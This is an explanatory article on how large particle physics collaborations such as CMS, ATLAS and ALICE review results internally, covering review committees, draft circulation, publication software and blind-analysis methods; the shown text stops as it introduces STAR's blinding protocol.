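# Internal review of results in large particle physics collaborations, and its use in AI research pipelines

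## What is internal review in a particle physics collaboration, and why does it exist?

In internal review, members of a large particle physics experiment check one another's results before anyone outside sees them. The best-known cases are ATLAS and CMS, two of the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. Physicists on these experiments read and question each result in several rounds, over months and sometimes years, before they send a paper to a journal. The journal's referees then review it again. Developers of AI research systems have recently begun to copy this process, using AI models as analysts and reviewers.

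A collaboration is the organisation that runs such an experiment and signs its papers jointly. In mid-2026, *The Collaboration*, a page on the ATLAS experiment's public website, listed over 5,500 members at more than 170 institutions in 40 countries. About 3,000 of them count as scientific authors. Very few members work on any one paper. A small team of analysts carries out each study of the data, which physicists call an analysis. A convener, a physicist appointed for a fixed term to lead a working group, oversees that analysis and others on related subjects.

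### What an analysis produces

Protons collide inside ATLAS and CMS roughly a billion times a second, and each experiment can record about a thousand of those collisions, or "events". An automatic system immediately chooses which events to keep, and the rest are permanently lost. Software then turns the electronic signals into particle tracks and energies. Specialist groups calibrate these for the whole collaboration, and analysts start from the calibrated data.

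*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2021) divides analyses into two classes. Some measure a quantity, such as the mass of the Higgs boson, and report a value with its uncertainty. Others test whether the data favour some new particle or process over the known ones alone. Most searches in this second class find nothing and report a limit, which states that the particle, if it exists, must be heavier than some mass or produced below some rate, because otherwise the analysts would have seen it. Collaborations routinely publish these null results.

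Large collaborations produce many results. For one conference in the summer of 2026, CMS (2026) announced 28 new ones, including an upper limit on how often the W boson decays into three hadrons (particles made of quarks) and the first observation of high-energy scattering between leptons (the family of particles that includes the electron).

### How a search works

A search looks for a signal, the process the analysts hope to find, among background, the known processes that leave similar traces in the detector. The analysts choose a signal region, the part of the data where a real new particle would add noticeably to the number of events. An excess is the number of events above the background estimate, so if the estimate is wrong, the excess may be wrong too.

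The prediction usually begins with simulation. Programs generate artificial collisions from known physics, pass the particles through a detailed model of the detector, and reconstruct the outcome with the same software that handles real data. Since no simulation is perfect, analysts correct it in a control region, a part of the data rich in one kind of background and with little or no signal. Baak, Besjes and colleagues (2014), in *HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis*, describe the program that became standard in one large family of ATLAS searches, and give the correction as

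$$N_{\text{signal region}}^{\text{estimated}} = N_{\text{control region}}^{\text{observed}} \times \frac{\text{simulated events in signal region}}{\text{simulated events in control region}}$$

Suppose the simulation predicts 200 background events in the control region and 20 in the signal region, and the analysts count 240 events in the control region in the real data. They then raise the estimate for the signal region from 20 to 24. Because this method uses only the ratio of the two simulated numbers, a fault that inflates both by the same factor cancels out. The method assumes that the simulation gets the ratio right even where it gets the totals wrong. Analysts test that assumption by comparing prediction with data in a validation region, which lies between the other two, before they go further.

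Until this point, the analysts have normally not looked at the signal region. Blinding means hiding the decisive data, or the final number, from them while they settle their method, so that they cannot steer the method, knowingly or not, towards the answer they want. Unblinding, or "opening the box", means revealing the data or number after the analysts have frozen the method, after which the code and procedure do not change.

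Any estimate has statistical uncertainty, which comes from the randomness of counting and shrinks as data accumulate, and systematic uncertainty, which comes from the method, the detector or the simulation. Papers quote the two separately, each with its own plus-or-minus figure. If the energy scale is off by one per cent, it is off in the same direction every time, so repeating the measurement does not expose the error. More data alone does not remove systematic uncertainty, though larger control regions often help to reduce it. Junk and Lyons consider the most troublesome sources of systematic error to be the ones that analysts neglect or wrongly dismiss. No formula can identify a source that analysts have missed, so somebody has to think of it, and a colleague who has spent years on the relevant part of the detector is more likely than most to do so.

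### Three sigma and five sigma

When the count in the signal region exceeds the estimate, the analysts calculate a p-value, the probability that background alone would fluctuate at least that far. Physicists convert the p-value into a number of standard deviations ("sigma"), using the area in one tail of a bell curve. Three sigma corresponds to a probability of 0.00135, or about 1 in 740, and five sigma to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, or about 1 in 3.5 million. By convention, a three-sigma result counts as "evidence for" an effect and a five-sigma result as its "discovery" (*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics*, 2019).

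The p-value is not the probability that the new particle is absent. Junk and Lyons illustrate this by noting that even if half of all murderers eat toast for breakfast, the chance that a given toast-eater is a murderer is much smaller.

The five-sigma threshold is strict partly because past effects of three and four sigma have often faded when more data came in, and withdrawing a discovery is embarrassing for everyone whose name is on it. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, also point out that somebody who scans many possible masses will probably find a bump somewhere by chance. Analysts can correct for the range they scanned themselves, which turns a "local" significance into a lower "global" one, but nobody formally corrects for the hundreds of other searches that the same collaboration is running. A three-sigma bump that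 looks exciting in one search may therefore be unremarkable across the whole experiment, and the five-sigma rule serves as a rough safety margin for this. When ATLAS and CMS reported the Higgs boson in 2012, their local significances were 5.9 and 5.0 sigma.

The five-sigma rule does not protect against mistakes. In the invented search above, with 24 expected background events, about 41 observed events would make three sigma and about 53 would make five, ignoring systematic uncertainty. If the analysts had overlooked a source of background and the true expectation was 34, the same 53 events would amount to only about three sigma, and nothing in the original calculation would reveal the problem. Junk and Lyons point out that an error not covered by the stated uncertainties can produce a false discovery of any significance. Five sigma more or less rules out luck as an explanation, but it does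 not rule out human error, and catching human error is the main purpose of review.

### Why physicists check their own results first

A journal referee can read a paper closely, but checking its result takes the data, the software and a working knowledge of the detector, most of which are inside the collaboration. In its open data policy, CERN (2020) states that the full raw data from the LHC experiments cannot practically be made usable outside them, and warns that outside users will lack the "tacit knowledge" members have built up over decades. The experiments do release processed data after a delay. According to *CMS Open Data* (Bellis and McCauley, 2026), the rule at CMS is to release half of the data after six years and the rest within ten, with a tighter limit on the amount released while the collider is still due to deliver similar collisions.

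A referee cannot rerun the analysis in a CMS paper that uses recent collisions, because the collaboration releases its data years after recording them. CMS has made more than four petabytes public, and outside physicists have published research with it. But in April 2026 the collaboration was still preparing its 2017 data for release, and in July it was presenting results that drew on collisions recorded in 2026.

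Analysts document their work in an internal analysis note, which is far longer than the paper and is what internal reviewers read. Boumediene, Gangler and colleagues (2022), in *Recognition of Individuals in Large Collaborations*, consulted 64 collaborations in particle, nuclear and astroparticle physics and found that most opposed publishing these notes. Their reasons were that mistakes would become public, that rivals could scoop the results, and that members would compete to write notes at the expense of work on the detector. One collaboration remarked that keeping the notes private fits poorly with open science, since the public pays for the machines. The objection seems fair, and it matters for review because only members of the collaboration can check notes that aren't published.

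Most repetition of the work also happens inside the collaboration. Junk and Lyons distinguish reproducing a result, which means getting the same answer from the same data and methods, from replicating it with new data or a new technique. Collaborations reproduce results constantly. A new graduate student who inherits an analysis typically begins by redoing the predecessor's work, and automated systems rebuild the shared software after changes and compare its output with earlier results. But rerunning a flawed analysis gives the same flawed answer, so people also have to review the assumptions. Junk and Lyons report that this review often catches simple slips, such as a calibration factor nobody applied, and subtler ones, such as a selection that the analysts adjusted after looking at the data. They worry that outsiders who reanalyse public data may have no equivalent safeguard.

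Replicating a result requires another experiment, and there are few because they are so expensive. ATLAS and CMS use different detector technologies on collisions from the same beams, partly so that each can check the other, and they announced the Higgs boson together. But agreement between experiments is not conclusive. In 2003, four experiments reported evidence, at four to five sigma, for a five-quark particle named the Θ⁺, and six more followed over the next couple of years. Studies with far more events then found no sign of it, and physicists concluded that the particle does not exist. A collaboration that left all checking to other experiments would be relying on a safeguard that has failed before and that operates only after publication.

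By default, every eligible member of a collaboration signs every physics paper, including the people who built the magnets or maintain the software. *Report by the Working Group on Authorship in Large Scientific Collaborations* (Aihara, Foa and colleagues, 2005), from the international physics union, explains this custom as a recognition that results come from the joint effort of the whole collaboration, including internal refereeing. It also acknowledges that very few signatories, if any, had read and understood every paper from BaBar or Belle, two experiments of the time that were each producing about a hundred journal and conference papers a year. Belle had started asking members to confirm, for each paper, that they had read the text and agreed with it, and fewer than half of those eligible were signing. The LHC collaborations chose to keep signing by default.

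Most signatories are therefore vouching for work they have not checked themselves, and they need a reason to trust it. Boaz Klima, who chaired the CMS publications committee, said in Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper*, "We can't make mistakes or else we jeopardize the reputations of thousands of scientists." This risk also gives members who did not work on an analysis a reason to read it critically. In a 2011 account of how its papers are produced, CMS calls contributing to each paper a "right and duty" of everyone in the collaboration. Members who remain unconvinced can ask to have their names removed, but this happens very rarely. If many did so at once, readers would take it as a warning.

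### What journal referees still add

Internal reviewers have two advantages that journal referees lack. They can see the analysis note and the data, and ask the analysts for further studies. They can also start while the signal region is still hidden and judge the method before anyone knows what the result will be, whereas a referee receives a finished result.

Internal reviewers are also more numerous. After a small appointed committee had reviewed the CMS search for three heavy bosons produced at once, the team circulated its draft to the whole collaboration. According to Symmetry, comments from colleagues who were not specialists in the subject made the team realise that the results could mislead readers in a way it had not considered, and it reworked the paper.

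CMS says its internal review is so thorough that no journal would reject one of its papers, and that most are published without major changes. This is weaker evidence of thorough review than it seems, because journal referees cannot access the data and so cannot find most of the errors that matter. Their approval mainly shows that the paper is clear and its argument is coherent.

Journal referees do bring an outside perspective. Junk and Lyons warn that a collaboration can fall into "group-think" after repeating the same arguments to itself, and they note that referees sometimes find problems that thousands of authors missed. Many referees belong to rival collaborations, so they have a strong incentive to look closely. They could not have taken part earlier, because results stay confidential until the collaboration releases them. Outsiders are also better judges of whether the text makes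 sense to someone who was not in the meetings. According to Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, journals are also very reluctant to allow the word "discovery" in a title, abstract or conclusion when the result falls short of five sigma.

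## How does a result pass through review at CMS and ATLAS?

CMS described its review in a newsletter article in February 2011, and its public website still carries a shortened version. The full rules are internal. The same main stages appear in later sources, including slides for new members, a conference schedule from 2016 and an account of one paper from 2020, so the outline seems to have lasted, though some intervals and meetings may have changed. The fullest public description of the ATLAS process dates from May 2020.

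### From proposal to pre-approval at CMS

Physicists who want to do an analysis at CMS first present their idea to the conveners of a working group, such as the one for the Higgs boson or the top quark. If the conveners accept it, the topic gets an entry in the CMS Analysis Database, known to members as CADI, after its interface. Any member can look up which analyses are under way and who is doing them, and CMS says people are welcome to join them.

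The analysts then report regularly to their group. Olsen and Malgeri (2014) describe the support available to them in *Induction Session*, a set of slides for new members. The slides are dated 2014 but contain figures from June 2015. Specialist groups define how to recognise each kind of "object" in a collision, such as an electron, a muon or a jet (a narrow spray of particles). They also certify the settings and issue official recipes for using them. The working groups must make sure that their analysts follow these recipes. Analysts can take statistical questions to a Statistics Committee, which had 11 or 12 members at the time, and Olsen and Malgeri warn them against starting a "DIY statistics project".

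This arrangement saves reviewers a great deal of work, because they can check whether the analysts applied the standard electron selection correctly without testing again whether the selection works. But it also makes them less likely to notice a fault in the selection itself, which would affect every analysis that uses it.

When the conveners think an analysis is ready, they call a pre-approval meeting. The analysts must make their work available to the whole collaboration at least a week beforehand. At the meeting, one of them presents it and takes questions. CMS says the discussion can get "very heated".

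A CMS analysis note, unlike the paper, names the people who wrote it. According to Olsen and Malgeri, the note gets no wide review before it goes on file, only a check for inappropriate content, and the analysts are supposed to keep it up to date. So a note can be on file without anyone having checked the result.

Around the time of pre-approval, the analysis also gets an analysis review committee (ARC), typically of three people. The Physics Coordinator, who oversees physics analysis across CMS, and the chair of the Publications Committee appoint it together. Finding the right people is difficult, and they often ask senior members to suggest names. The committee joins shortly before the pre-approval meeting according to the 2011 article, and at that meeting according to Olsen and Malgeri. By then, the analysis is already well advanced.

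After pre-approval, the ARC takes over responsibility for the analysis from the working group. This handover probably matters more than the pre-approval meeting. The conveners have followed the project since they agreed to it, while the ARC is new to it and can question choices the working group has got used to.

### Approval and the first public version

The ARC sends questions to the analysts, who answer them and change the analysis where necessary. In a blinded search, the analysts normally need the committee's agreement before they look at the signal region. They can give their approval talk once they have dealt with every question from the committee and the pre-approval meeting.

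Under the 2011 procedure, CMS announces the talk two weeks ahead. At the same time, the analysts freeze their documents and release them to the collaboration, so that everyone reads the same version and can raise objections before the meeting. Olsen and Malgeri tell newcomers that the freeze exists to let the full collaboration comment, "not to punish the analyzers", which suggests that some analysts disliked it.

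Any member of CMS can ask questions at the talk. The Physics Coordinator follows the discussion and tries to judge whether any important point needs more scrutiny. The ARC then recommends either approval or more work. According to Olsen and Malgeri, approval requires the committee's "green light", among other conditions, and the talk takes place at a general meeting of the working group, called by the group's convener. They report one exception: the first results from the collider's restart at higher energy in 2015 went to a weekly general meeting instead.

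Conferences put this timetable under pressure. Fermilab's *The ICHEP race condition* reproduces part of the schedule that CMS set before a major conference beginning on 4 August 2016. Analysts needed the green light from their ARC by 15 July and approval a week later, by 22 July. If CMS still wanted two weeks' notice of each talk, analysts who worked up to the deadline had to freeze their documents before their ARC had finished reviewing them.

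Once a result is approved, CMS can show it publicly. If the paper is not ready, the collaboration can release a Physics Analysis Summary, a shorter document for use at conferences, which the whole collaboration also signs. Analysts who have already made a preliminary result public usually skip the summary and go straight to the paper. Members may present only approved material at conferences, according to *CMS Physics Analysis*, a wiki page that SPRACE, a Brazilian CMS group, last revised in 2016.

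The same page describes two approvals. The Physics Coordinator steers "physics approval", which roughly decides whether CMS believes the result. The Publications Committee is responsible for "publication approval", which roughly decides whether the paper is fit to send to a journal. The ARC follows the analysis through both. CMS can therefore announce a result before most of its members have seen a draft of the paper.

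### Collaboration-wide review and the final reading

In collaboration-wide review, everyone who will sign the paper may comment on its text and physics. This review can run alongside physics approval or after it. CMS physicists start signing papers a year after they join and stop a year after they leave, so some of those entitled to comment have already left the collaboration.

Members receive an email with a link to the draft and a deadline. According to SPRACE, the draft's web page links to the analysis notes, the discussion forum, the names of the ARC members and earlier comments. A member who doubts a number in the draft can therefore look up how the analysts obtained it.

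Few members can have time to review drafts often, though. By June 2015, CMS had submitted 400 papers based on the collider's first run and was publishing about two and a half a week. Another 128 were under review, 84 of them approaching pre-approval or further along. CMS also asks particular institutes to review particular papers, because some drafts might attract very few careful readers if it relied entirely on volunteers.

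The CMS team at CERN gets such a request every four to six weeks on average. Its guide, *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*, describes how members read a draft. The group leader finds two volunteers, typically a staff member and a fellow (a researcher on a fixed-term post). They collect comments from colleagues and sort them by line number. One volunteer then presents the paper at a group meeting, preferably in the second week of the review period, while the other takes notes. The group leader goes over the volunteers' report before they submit it. The group adopted this format fairly recently and found that more people took part and the comments improved.

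CMS reviewers sort their comments into two types. Type A comments address minor wording, such as replacing "accumulated" with "collected". Type B comments address the clarity and presentation of important parts of the analysis. The CERN group concentrates on Type B because authors already receive "tons of" Type A comments, many of which duplicate or contradict one another.

Much of the guide deals with tone. Reviewers should write "Have we considered...?" rather than "Have you considered...?", because their names will be on the paper too. They should call a mistake "incorrect", never "wrong", and follow each criticism with a suggested change. Even in a short review, they should at least check that the abstract, introduction, conclusion, plots and tables are clear. These rules are sensible, but they focus reviewers mainly on the paper and its readers. Someone following them would probably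 catch a confusing plot or an uncertainty missing from the text, but would find it much harder to catch a mistake in the analysis code.

A member who comments can expect a reply, but the public descriptions don't mention a right for any one member to veto a paper. The ARC and the Publications Committee assess the comments and decide when the paper is ready for its final reading. At that reading, the ARC, the analysts and others go through the entire text together. They check that it explains the physics clearly and follows the CMS style, which the Publications Committee sets for everything from symbols to descriptions of the detector. The committee then approves the paper, and CMS freezes it and sends it to a journal.

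### The three-boson paper

The 1000th paper from CMS reported the first observation of three heavy bosons produced together. These bosons are the W and the Z, which carry the weak force. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, predicts that this happens occasionally, so the analysts knew what to look for. They still needed two attempts, and Symmetry magazine followed their work from the first suggestion to the final paper.

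The idea came up about three years before the result, at a meeting of physicists from Fermilab and two Californian universities. Hannsjörg Weber, a postdoctoral researcher who had spent ten years looking for supersymmetry (a theory that predicts a family of undiscovered particles), pursued it with a small team. They presented a plan to the relevant CMS subgroup and got permission to continue, which Weber remembers as the easy part.

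The team's first complete analysis was not sensitive enough to separate so rare a process from the background. The standard CMS tools were not selective enough, so the team designed its own, which then had to pass the collaboration's quality control. During this work, the team merged with a group of physicists at Northwestern University who were interested in the same subject. The analysis was still not sensitive enough, but they published it in March 2019 as the collaboration's 899th paper.

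Review did not fail here, since the analysts themselves saw that their method was too weak, and CMS published the search even though they had not found the signal. They had searched only for three W bosons, and the work led them to include every combination of W and Z bosons. Two more institutes joined, and two graduate students who specialised in machine learning began building new software to pick out the signal. After nine months, the analysts were confident that they could see the process if it was there.

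They then had to persuade their colleagues, who according to Weber are "extra stringent" with anyone claiming a discovery. The conveners and then the ARC questioned them over several rounds, while the decisive data stayed hidden. When they got permission to unblind, they saw the signal within hours. They immediately started listing objections reviewers might raise, which helped them answer the ARC's remaining questions quickly.

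During collaboration-wide review, comments from non-specialists unexpectedly showed that readers could misunderstand the results. The analysts replied to every comment. After another month of intense review and a final reading, CMS submitted the reworked paper to *Physical Review Letters* in June 2020. The review had taken about four months.

This is a single case, and it comes from an article celebrating a milestone. Symmetry does not explain what the misunderstanding was, so it is hard to tell how much harm it would have done if published. The analysts and their closest reviewers might have missed it because they already knew what the results meant, which made it harder for them to notice how somebody else might read them.

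The comments came during a stage of review that CMS does not require before it shows a result at a conference. If the analysts had released a summary straight after physics approval, outsiders could have seen the misleading version first.

### The route through ATLAS

ATLAS sends each draft paper to its whole membership twice. *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the publication process into Phase 0, Phase 1, Phase 2 and submission.

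In Phase 0, the analysts form a team, and ATLAS identifies the conveners who will oversee it. Conveners usually serve for two years. A convener requests an Editorial Board, and the chair of the Publication Committee appoints its members. The analysts also set out the paper's main physics goals, and they start on the first draft and its supporting documents only after the proposal is approved.

The Editorial Board does much the same job as the ARC at CMS, but it starts before the paper is written. It makes sure that the analysts follow ATLAS policies, reviews the analysis and its documentation, and decides whether the work is worth publishing in the form proposed. Formally, this gives it more power than an ARC, whose opinion goes to a meeting where the Physics Coordinator also weighs the objections. It is less clear how finished an analysis usually is when the board first sees it, because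 Araque Espinosa and colleagues say that physicists start writing once their analysis is finished, but also describe Phase 0 as the stage that fixes the goals.

The board has not always had both tasks. According to ATLAS e-News, the collaboration's newsletter, one early paper had a Review Committee that followed the analysis and an Editorial Board that finalised the paper. At least one physicist served on both.

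In Phase 1, once the draft has passed its first checks, it goes to the collaboration for comment. Members then discuss these comments and the Editorial Board's views at a paper approval meeting. In Phase 2, the revised draft is sent to the collaboration again, and a closure meeting ends the editing. The chair of the Publication Committee signs off the text, followed by the spokesperson, who heads the collaboration and bears final responsibility for the scientific quality of its results. The spokesperson reviews every paper but may delegate the signature.

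The Physics Office, a team of physicists and engineers that supports the collaboration's committees, then posts the paper publicly and sends it to the journal. When referees reply, the analysts and the Editorial Board together prepare a formal answer to each question. The board is therefore involved with a paper for longer than any other reviewers.

One ATLAS physicist described the process from the analyst's side in a blog post for the collaboration. After writing the documentation, the analysts presented their result to the top-quark group, discussed it with the Editorial Board, circulated it and took it to the collaboration-wide meeting. The review went fairly smoothly because they had put a very similar analysis through review for an earlier conference. The physicist, who was away on the day of the approval talk, still spent that morning worrying that somebody would ask for more work.

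In an October 2020 talk, ATLAS (2020) acknowledged that approving an analysis and writing it up can be "long and sometimes painful". The collaboration was reviewing the process at the time and hoped to drop steps that brought little benefit, so parts of the process described here may have changed.

### How the routes compare

ALICE, a third LHC experiment that mainly studies collisions of heavy nuclei, combines features of the CMS and ATLAS review systems. Broz's *An analysis in ALICE*, an undated set of slides for students, describes ALICE's review rules.

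| | CMS | ATLAS | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| How work starts | Conveners accept a proposal | Team, conveners and goals settled in Phase 0 | Analysts start with a supervisor, then report to a group |
| Appointed reviewers | ARC, typically of three people | Editorial Board | A review committee for the analysis, then an Internal Review Committee for analysis and paper |
| When they arrive | Around pre-approval | Before the first draft of the paper | When the analysis is well advanced, and again when a full draft exists |
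| Approval of the physics | Approval talk, with the ARC's green light | Editorial Board, then approval meeting after the first circulation | Physics Forum and Physics Board |
| Preliminary results | Physics Analysis Summary | Conference note | Approved preliminary figures |
| Circulations of the draft paper | One | Two | Two, of 10 and at least 5 working days |
| Last internal step | Final reading and approval by the Publications Committee | Closure meeting, then sign-off by committee chair and spokesperson | Second collaboration review |

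The most important difference is ALICE's second circulation. Broz explains that its main purpose is to let members verify that the authors have dealt with the points from the first round, although it occasionally turns up a significant new problem. The people who raised an objection can therefore judge the answer, whereas at CMS that judgement falls mainly to the ARC and the Publications Committee. A second round takes time, but it protects against authors who reply to a comment politely and change very little.

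ATLAS also holds its paper approval meeting after the membership has read the draft, whereas CMS can approve the physics first. The ATLAS order would make a misunderstanding like the one in the three-boson paper more likely to surface before approval. This advantage applies only to full papers, because other ATLAS documents, including conference notes, normally skip some of the steps.

ALICE makes sure that at least a few non-specialists read each draft. Its Internal Review Committee must include people who are not experts in the subject, and its Editorial Board asks up to five institutes to comment on the draft in detail. CMS got its most useful comments on the three-boson paper from people outside the field, but they had only happened to read it.

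### What the software tracks and checks

A collaboration with dozens of papers in progress needs to track where each one stands and who must act next. ATLAS does this with a system called FENCE, which represents the review as a fixed set of steps with permitted moves between them. Each paper has a page showing its past, current and upcoming steps. When the responsible person fills in the required details and presses "Proceed", the system records the decision and emails instructions to whoever must act next. For example, after the Publication Committee chair enters the members of an Editorial Board, FENCE creates a mailing list for them and emails them instructions to continue.

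FENCE also creates a repository for the internal note and later another for the paper, both on GitLab, a platform that keeps every past version of a document. It fills each repository with a standard template and limits access to the people involved. ATLAS launched the present system in late 2017. Before that, authors and the Physics Office exchanged many emails about house rules and sometimes made conflicting changes to the same text.

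Every time an author saves a change to the shared draft, GitLab runs automatic checks. It first confirms that the checking program is up to date, then looks for formatting errors, tests the draft against ATLAS rules for publications, and tries to build the finished document.

When the paper is ready, an author asks to move it into a protected area that only authorised staff can change. A Physics Office member must accept the request before the software prepares the files for the journal. The software merges the text into a single file, renames the figures, and deletes the authors' hidden comments, which might otherwise become public with the source files.

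The most elaborate check comes after the journal has accepted the paper. Physics Office staff used to compare the journal's proofs by hand with the official list of authors and about 200 institutes. A program called the proof checker now does most of this. It looks for the closest match to each name by counting the single-character changes between two pieces of text. "Maurizio" and "Fabrizio", for example, are two changes apart. Accented letters and different ways of writing an address still cause many false alarms, so staff keep a list of acceptable variants and inspect the remaining differences.

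All these checks concern the document and its administration, while people at ATLAS made all the scientific judgements in the process. Araque Espinosa and colleagues describe no automatic test of a background estimate or a systematic uncertainty. The software can ensure that a paper goes through the Editorial Board, but it cannot check whether the board read the analysis note carefully.

Other LHC experiments have adopted the same system. LHCb, which studies particles containing bottom and charm quarks, redesigned it to be more modular, and ALICE also uses it. *Migration of CADI to Fence* (2025) reports that CMS is now moving its own database to it. In a poster with the same title, Imran, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) listed differences in the experiments' rules among the obstacles, along with missing documentation and code specific to LHCb. The LHCb version had no module for notes, so CMS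 was adding one.

Most papers from CERN experiments also need approval from a committee of the laboratory's Experimental Physics department. CERN's *Committee approval process* estimates a wait of one week, or two days in urgent cases, so this check is presumably much lighter than the months of review before it. The collaboration can upload a newer version after approval, and CERN's system then publishes the latest one, which is "not necessarily the one that was approved". Late changes are probably harmless corrections in most cases, but it is up to the collaboration to make sure of that.

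## When may analysts look at the hidden data?

Like CMS, other collaborations make analysts wait for reviewers before unblinding a search. This slows the analysts down, but it protects the result from errors that even honest, careful people make once they know the answer.

### How knowing the answer distorts an analysis

Barlow, in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* (2003), describes how an analysis often ends. A physicist extracts a result and compares it with accepted theory or earlier experiments. If they disagree, the physicist looks for a bug, probably finds one, fixes it and compares again, until the agreement is acceptable. Each fix may be correct, but the physicist stops looking when the answer looks right, even if substantial bugs remain. An error that pushes the result towards the expected value is therefore likely to stay in.

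Stopping bias occurs when analysts stop looking for errors once a result matches what they expect. Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, quotes Richard Feynman's example of the measurements that followed Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron. Physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, and those who got a number closer to his didn't look as hard. Stopping bias therefore tends to hide new effects, because it favours what people already believe.

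It is hard to show how often this happens. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* (2003), examined measurements of the ratio between the lifetimes of two B mesons (particles containing a bottom quark). If the stated uncertainties were right, the usual measure of scatter, χ², should have been around 13. It was 4.5, and chance would produce agreement that close only 1.5% of the time. Barlow mentions measurements of the weak force from two colliders that also agreed "far too well". Stopping bias could explain such close agreement, but so could overstated uncertainties. Barlow complains in the same article that physicists often overstate their uncertainties and call it being "conservative".

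*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (Lyons, 2016) describes a group that claimed to have found free quarks, although quarks normally exist only inside larger particles. Luis Alvarez noticed that the group's analysis involved several corrections to the raw data and decisions about which experimental runs to accept, and he suggested that the group do the analysis blind. The group published no further results on free quarks.

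Knowing the answer can also create a false signal. Analysts must choose a selection, the requirements an event must meet to count, such as a minimum energy. Roodman points out that a range of values often works equally well, but the result shifts slightly depending on which one is used. An analyst who can see those shifts may unintentionally choose the value that gives the most interesting result.

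Suppose there is no new particle, and the analysts try 20 independent selections. Each has a probability of 0.00135 of showing an excess of three sigma or more by chance. The probability that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.00135)^{20}\approx 0.027$$

or about 2.7%, compared with 0.135% for a single selection. A reader who sees only the successful selection has no way of knowing. Selections applied to the same data overlap, so 20 real ones would raise the risk by less than this. On the other hand, analysts with a fast computer can try far more than 20. A five-sigma result is less fragile, since 20 independent tries would weaken it only to the equivalent of about 4.4.

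Analysts who have already seen the data can still limit the bias this causes. Junk and Lyons advise them to pick the selection with the best expected sensitivity, which they can calculate without using the observed result. But they admit that analysts can still bias the result by trying many improvements and keeping only those that also move it the way they want. If reviewers discover that analysts tuned a selection to enlarge a signal, the analysts have to discard the data they used for tuning and find more. Hiding the data from the start usually takes much less work.

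### Ways of hiding the answer

The simplest method is to hide the signal region. Roodman traces it to a search for a kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, which physicists did not expect under the Standard Model. The experiment could detect one such decay among 10¹¹. Any signal would have appeared in a small box on a plot of two measured quantities, and the analysts hid the contents of that box until they had finished the analysis. Analysts generally make the hidden box somewhat larger than the final signal region, so that they can also choose the region's exact boundaries without bias.

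Hiding the signal region in a box works well when analysts know where to look for the signal. A search for a new particle of unknown mass has no obvious place to put the box, although Roodman thinks such searches may be the most vulnerable to bias. Hiding data is also harder in large collaborations, because one team's control region may be another team's signal region.

Precision measurements need something different, since the analysts have to work with the very events that contain the answer. KTeV, a Fermilab experiment that measured a tiny difference between matter and antimatter in kaon decays, built a secret into its fitting program:

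$$\text{displayed value} = (+1 \text{ or } -1)\times\text{true value} + C$$

The program chose both the sign and the constant $C$ at random and kept them hidden. When the analysts changed a selection, they could see how far the result moved but not whether it had gone up or down. They removed the offset only a week before announcing the value.

Sometimes the hidden value is a property of the apparatus. F. G. Dunnington, who published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in 1933, needed to know the angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to pick any angle around 340 degrees, and measured it accurately only when he was ready to publish. In the muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of the muon, two people from outside the collaboration set the frequency of a clock and kept the exact value secret while the analysts worked.

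BaBar needed more than a secret offset to hide its result. The experiment compared the decays of B mesons with those of their antiparticles, and anyone who saw a plot of the decay times could tell roughly how large the difference was. The analysts therefore also scrambled the plot by reversing the time axis for one of the two kinds of meson and shifting the zero point by an unknown amount. They couldn't draw the fitted curve over the data, because its shape would have revealed the answer, so they looked only at the gaps between the curve and the data. They later realised that a plot of both kinds added together would hide the difference just as well, with much less trouble.

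Other analysts open a small sample first, fix their method on it and then apply the method to the rest. If the sample is too small, problems in the background may not show up, and if it is too large, little of the data stays hidden. Junk and Lyons say that an analysis can be called fully blind only if the final result excludes the first sample. Excluding a tenth of the data increases the statistical uncertainty by only about 5%, which seems acceptable when events are plentiful, but a search expecting a handful of events can't spare many.

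Analysts are less likely to unblind themselves by accident with a secret offset than with a closed box, because the true value never appears on anyone's screen, whereas the events in a signal region are often on a disk that the analysts can read. Junk and Lyons say that partial blinding relies on members' good faith not to look. In *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, Chekanov (2021) notes that the same LHC team commonly processes the data, reconstructs the signal region and designs the selection, so its members could see the hidden events deliberately or by mistake.

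### What reviewers want to see first

Published accounts from experiments other than ATLAS and CMS show roughly what reviewers ask for. At BaBar, analysts presented their work while the answer was still hidden and made any changes at that stage. They unblinded once a wider analysis group or an internal review committee was satisfied. The collaboration had reservations at first, but blinding was standard practice there by 2003.

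Reviewers first need evidence that the background estimate works. When analysts check it in the control regions, they sometimes find an unexpected source of background or a badly calibrated part of the detector. If two control regions give different estimates, the difference often becomes part of the systematic uncertainty. Analysts can also look for a "standard candle", a well-established signal similar to the one they are searching for. If they can't find that signal at its known rate, reviewers have little reason to trust them when they report that a new particle is absent.

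Analysts can test the same thing with an injected signal, by adding simulated signal events of known strength and checking whether their method recovers them. *Investigation of Experimental Observables in Search of the Chiral Magnetic Effect* (2021) describes a version of this test for the STAR experiment, in which physicists ran the collaboration's frozen programs on simulated collisions containing injected signals of various strengths. Because the code was frozen, they couldn't use the results to improve it, but they learned how large an effect each method could detect.

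Reviewers also need the systematic uncertainties settled before unblinding, because analysts can easily adjust them afterwards. In the invented search described earlier, 53 events against an expected 24 gave a five-sigma excess. If the analysts decided after unblinding that their estimate could be off by five events, the excess would drop to a little over three sigma. Chekanov says it is not uncommon for physicists to enlarge their uncertainties when an unblinded result disagrees with expectation. The larger uncertainty may well be correct, but nobody can be sure of that if the analysts chose it after seeing the excess.

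Finally, the analysts freeze the code so that anyone can later check whether the program that produced the result is the one the reviewers approved.

### The STAR protocol

STAR is a detector at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2019) describes the STAR collaboration's blinding procedure, which is one of the most complete published.

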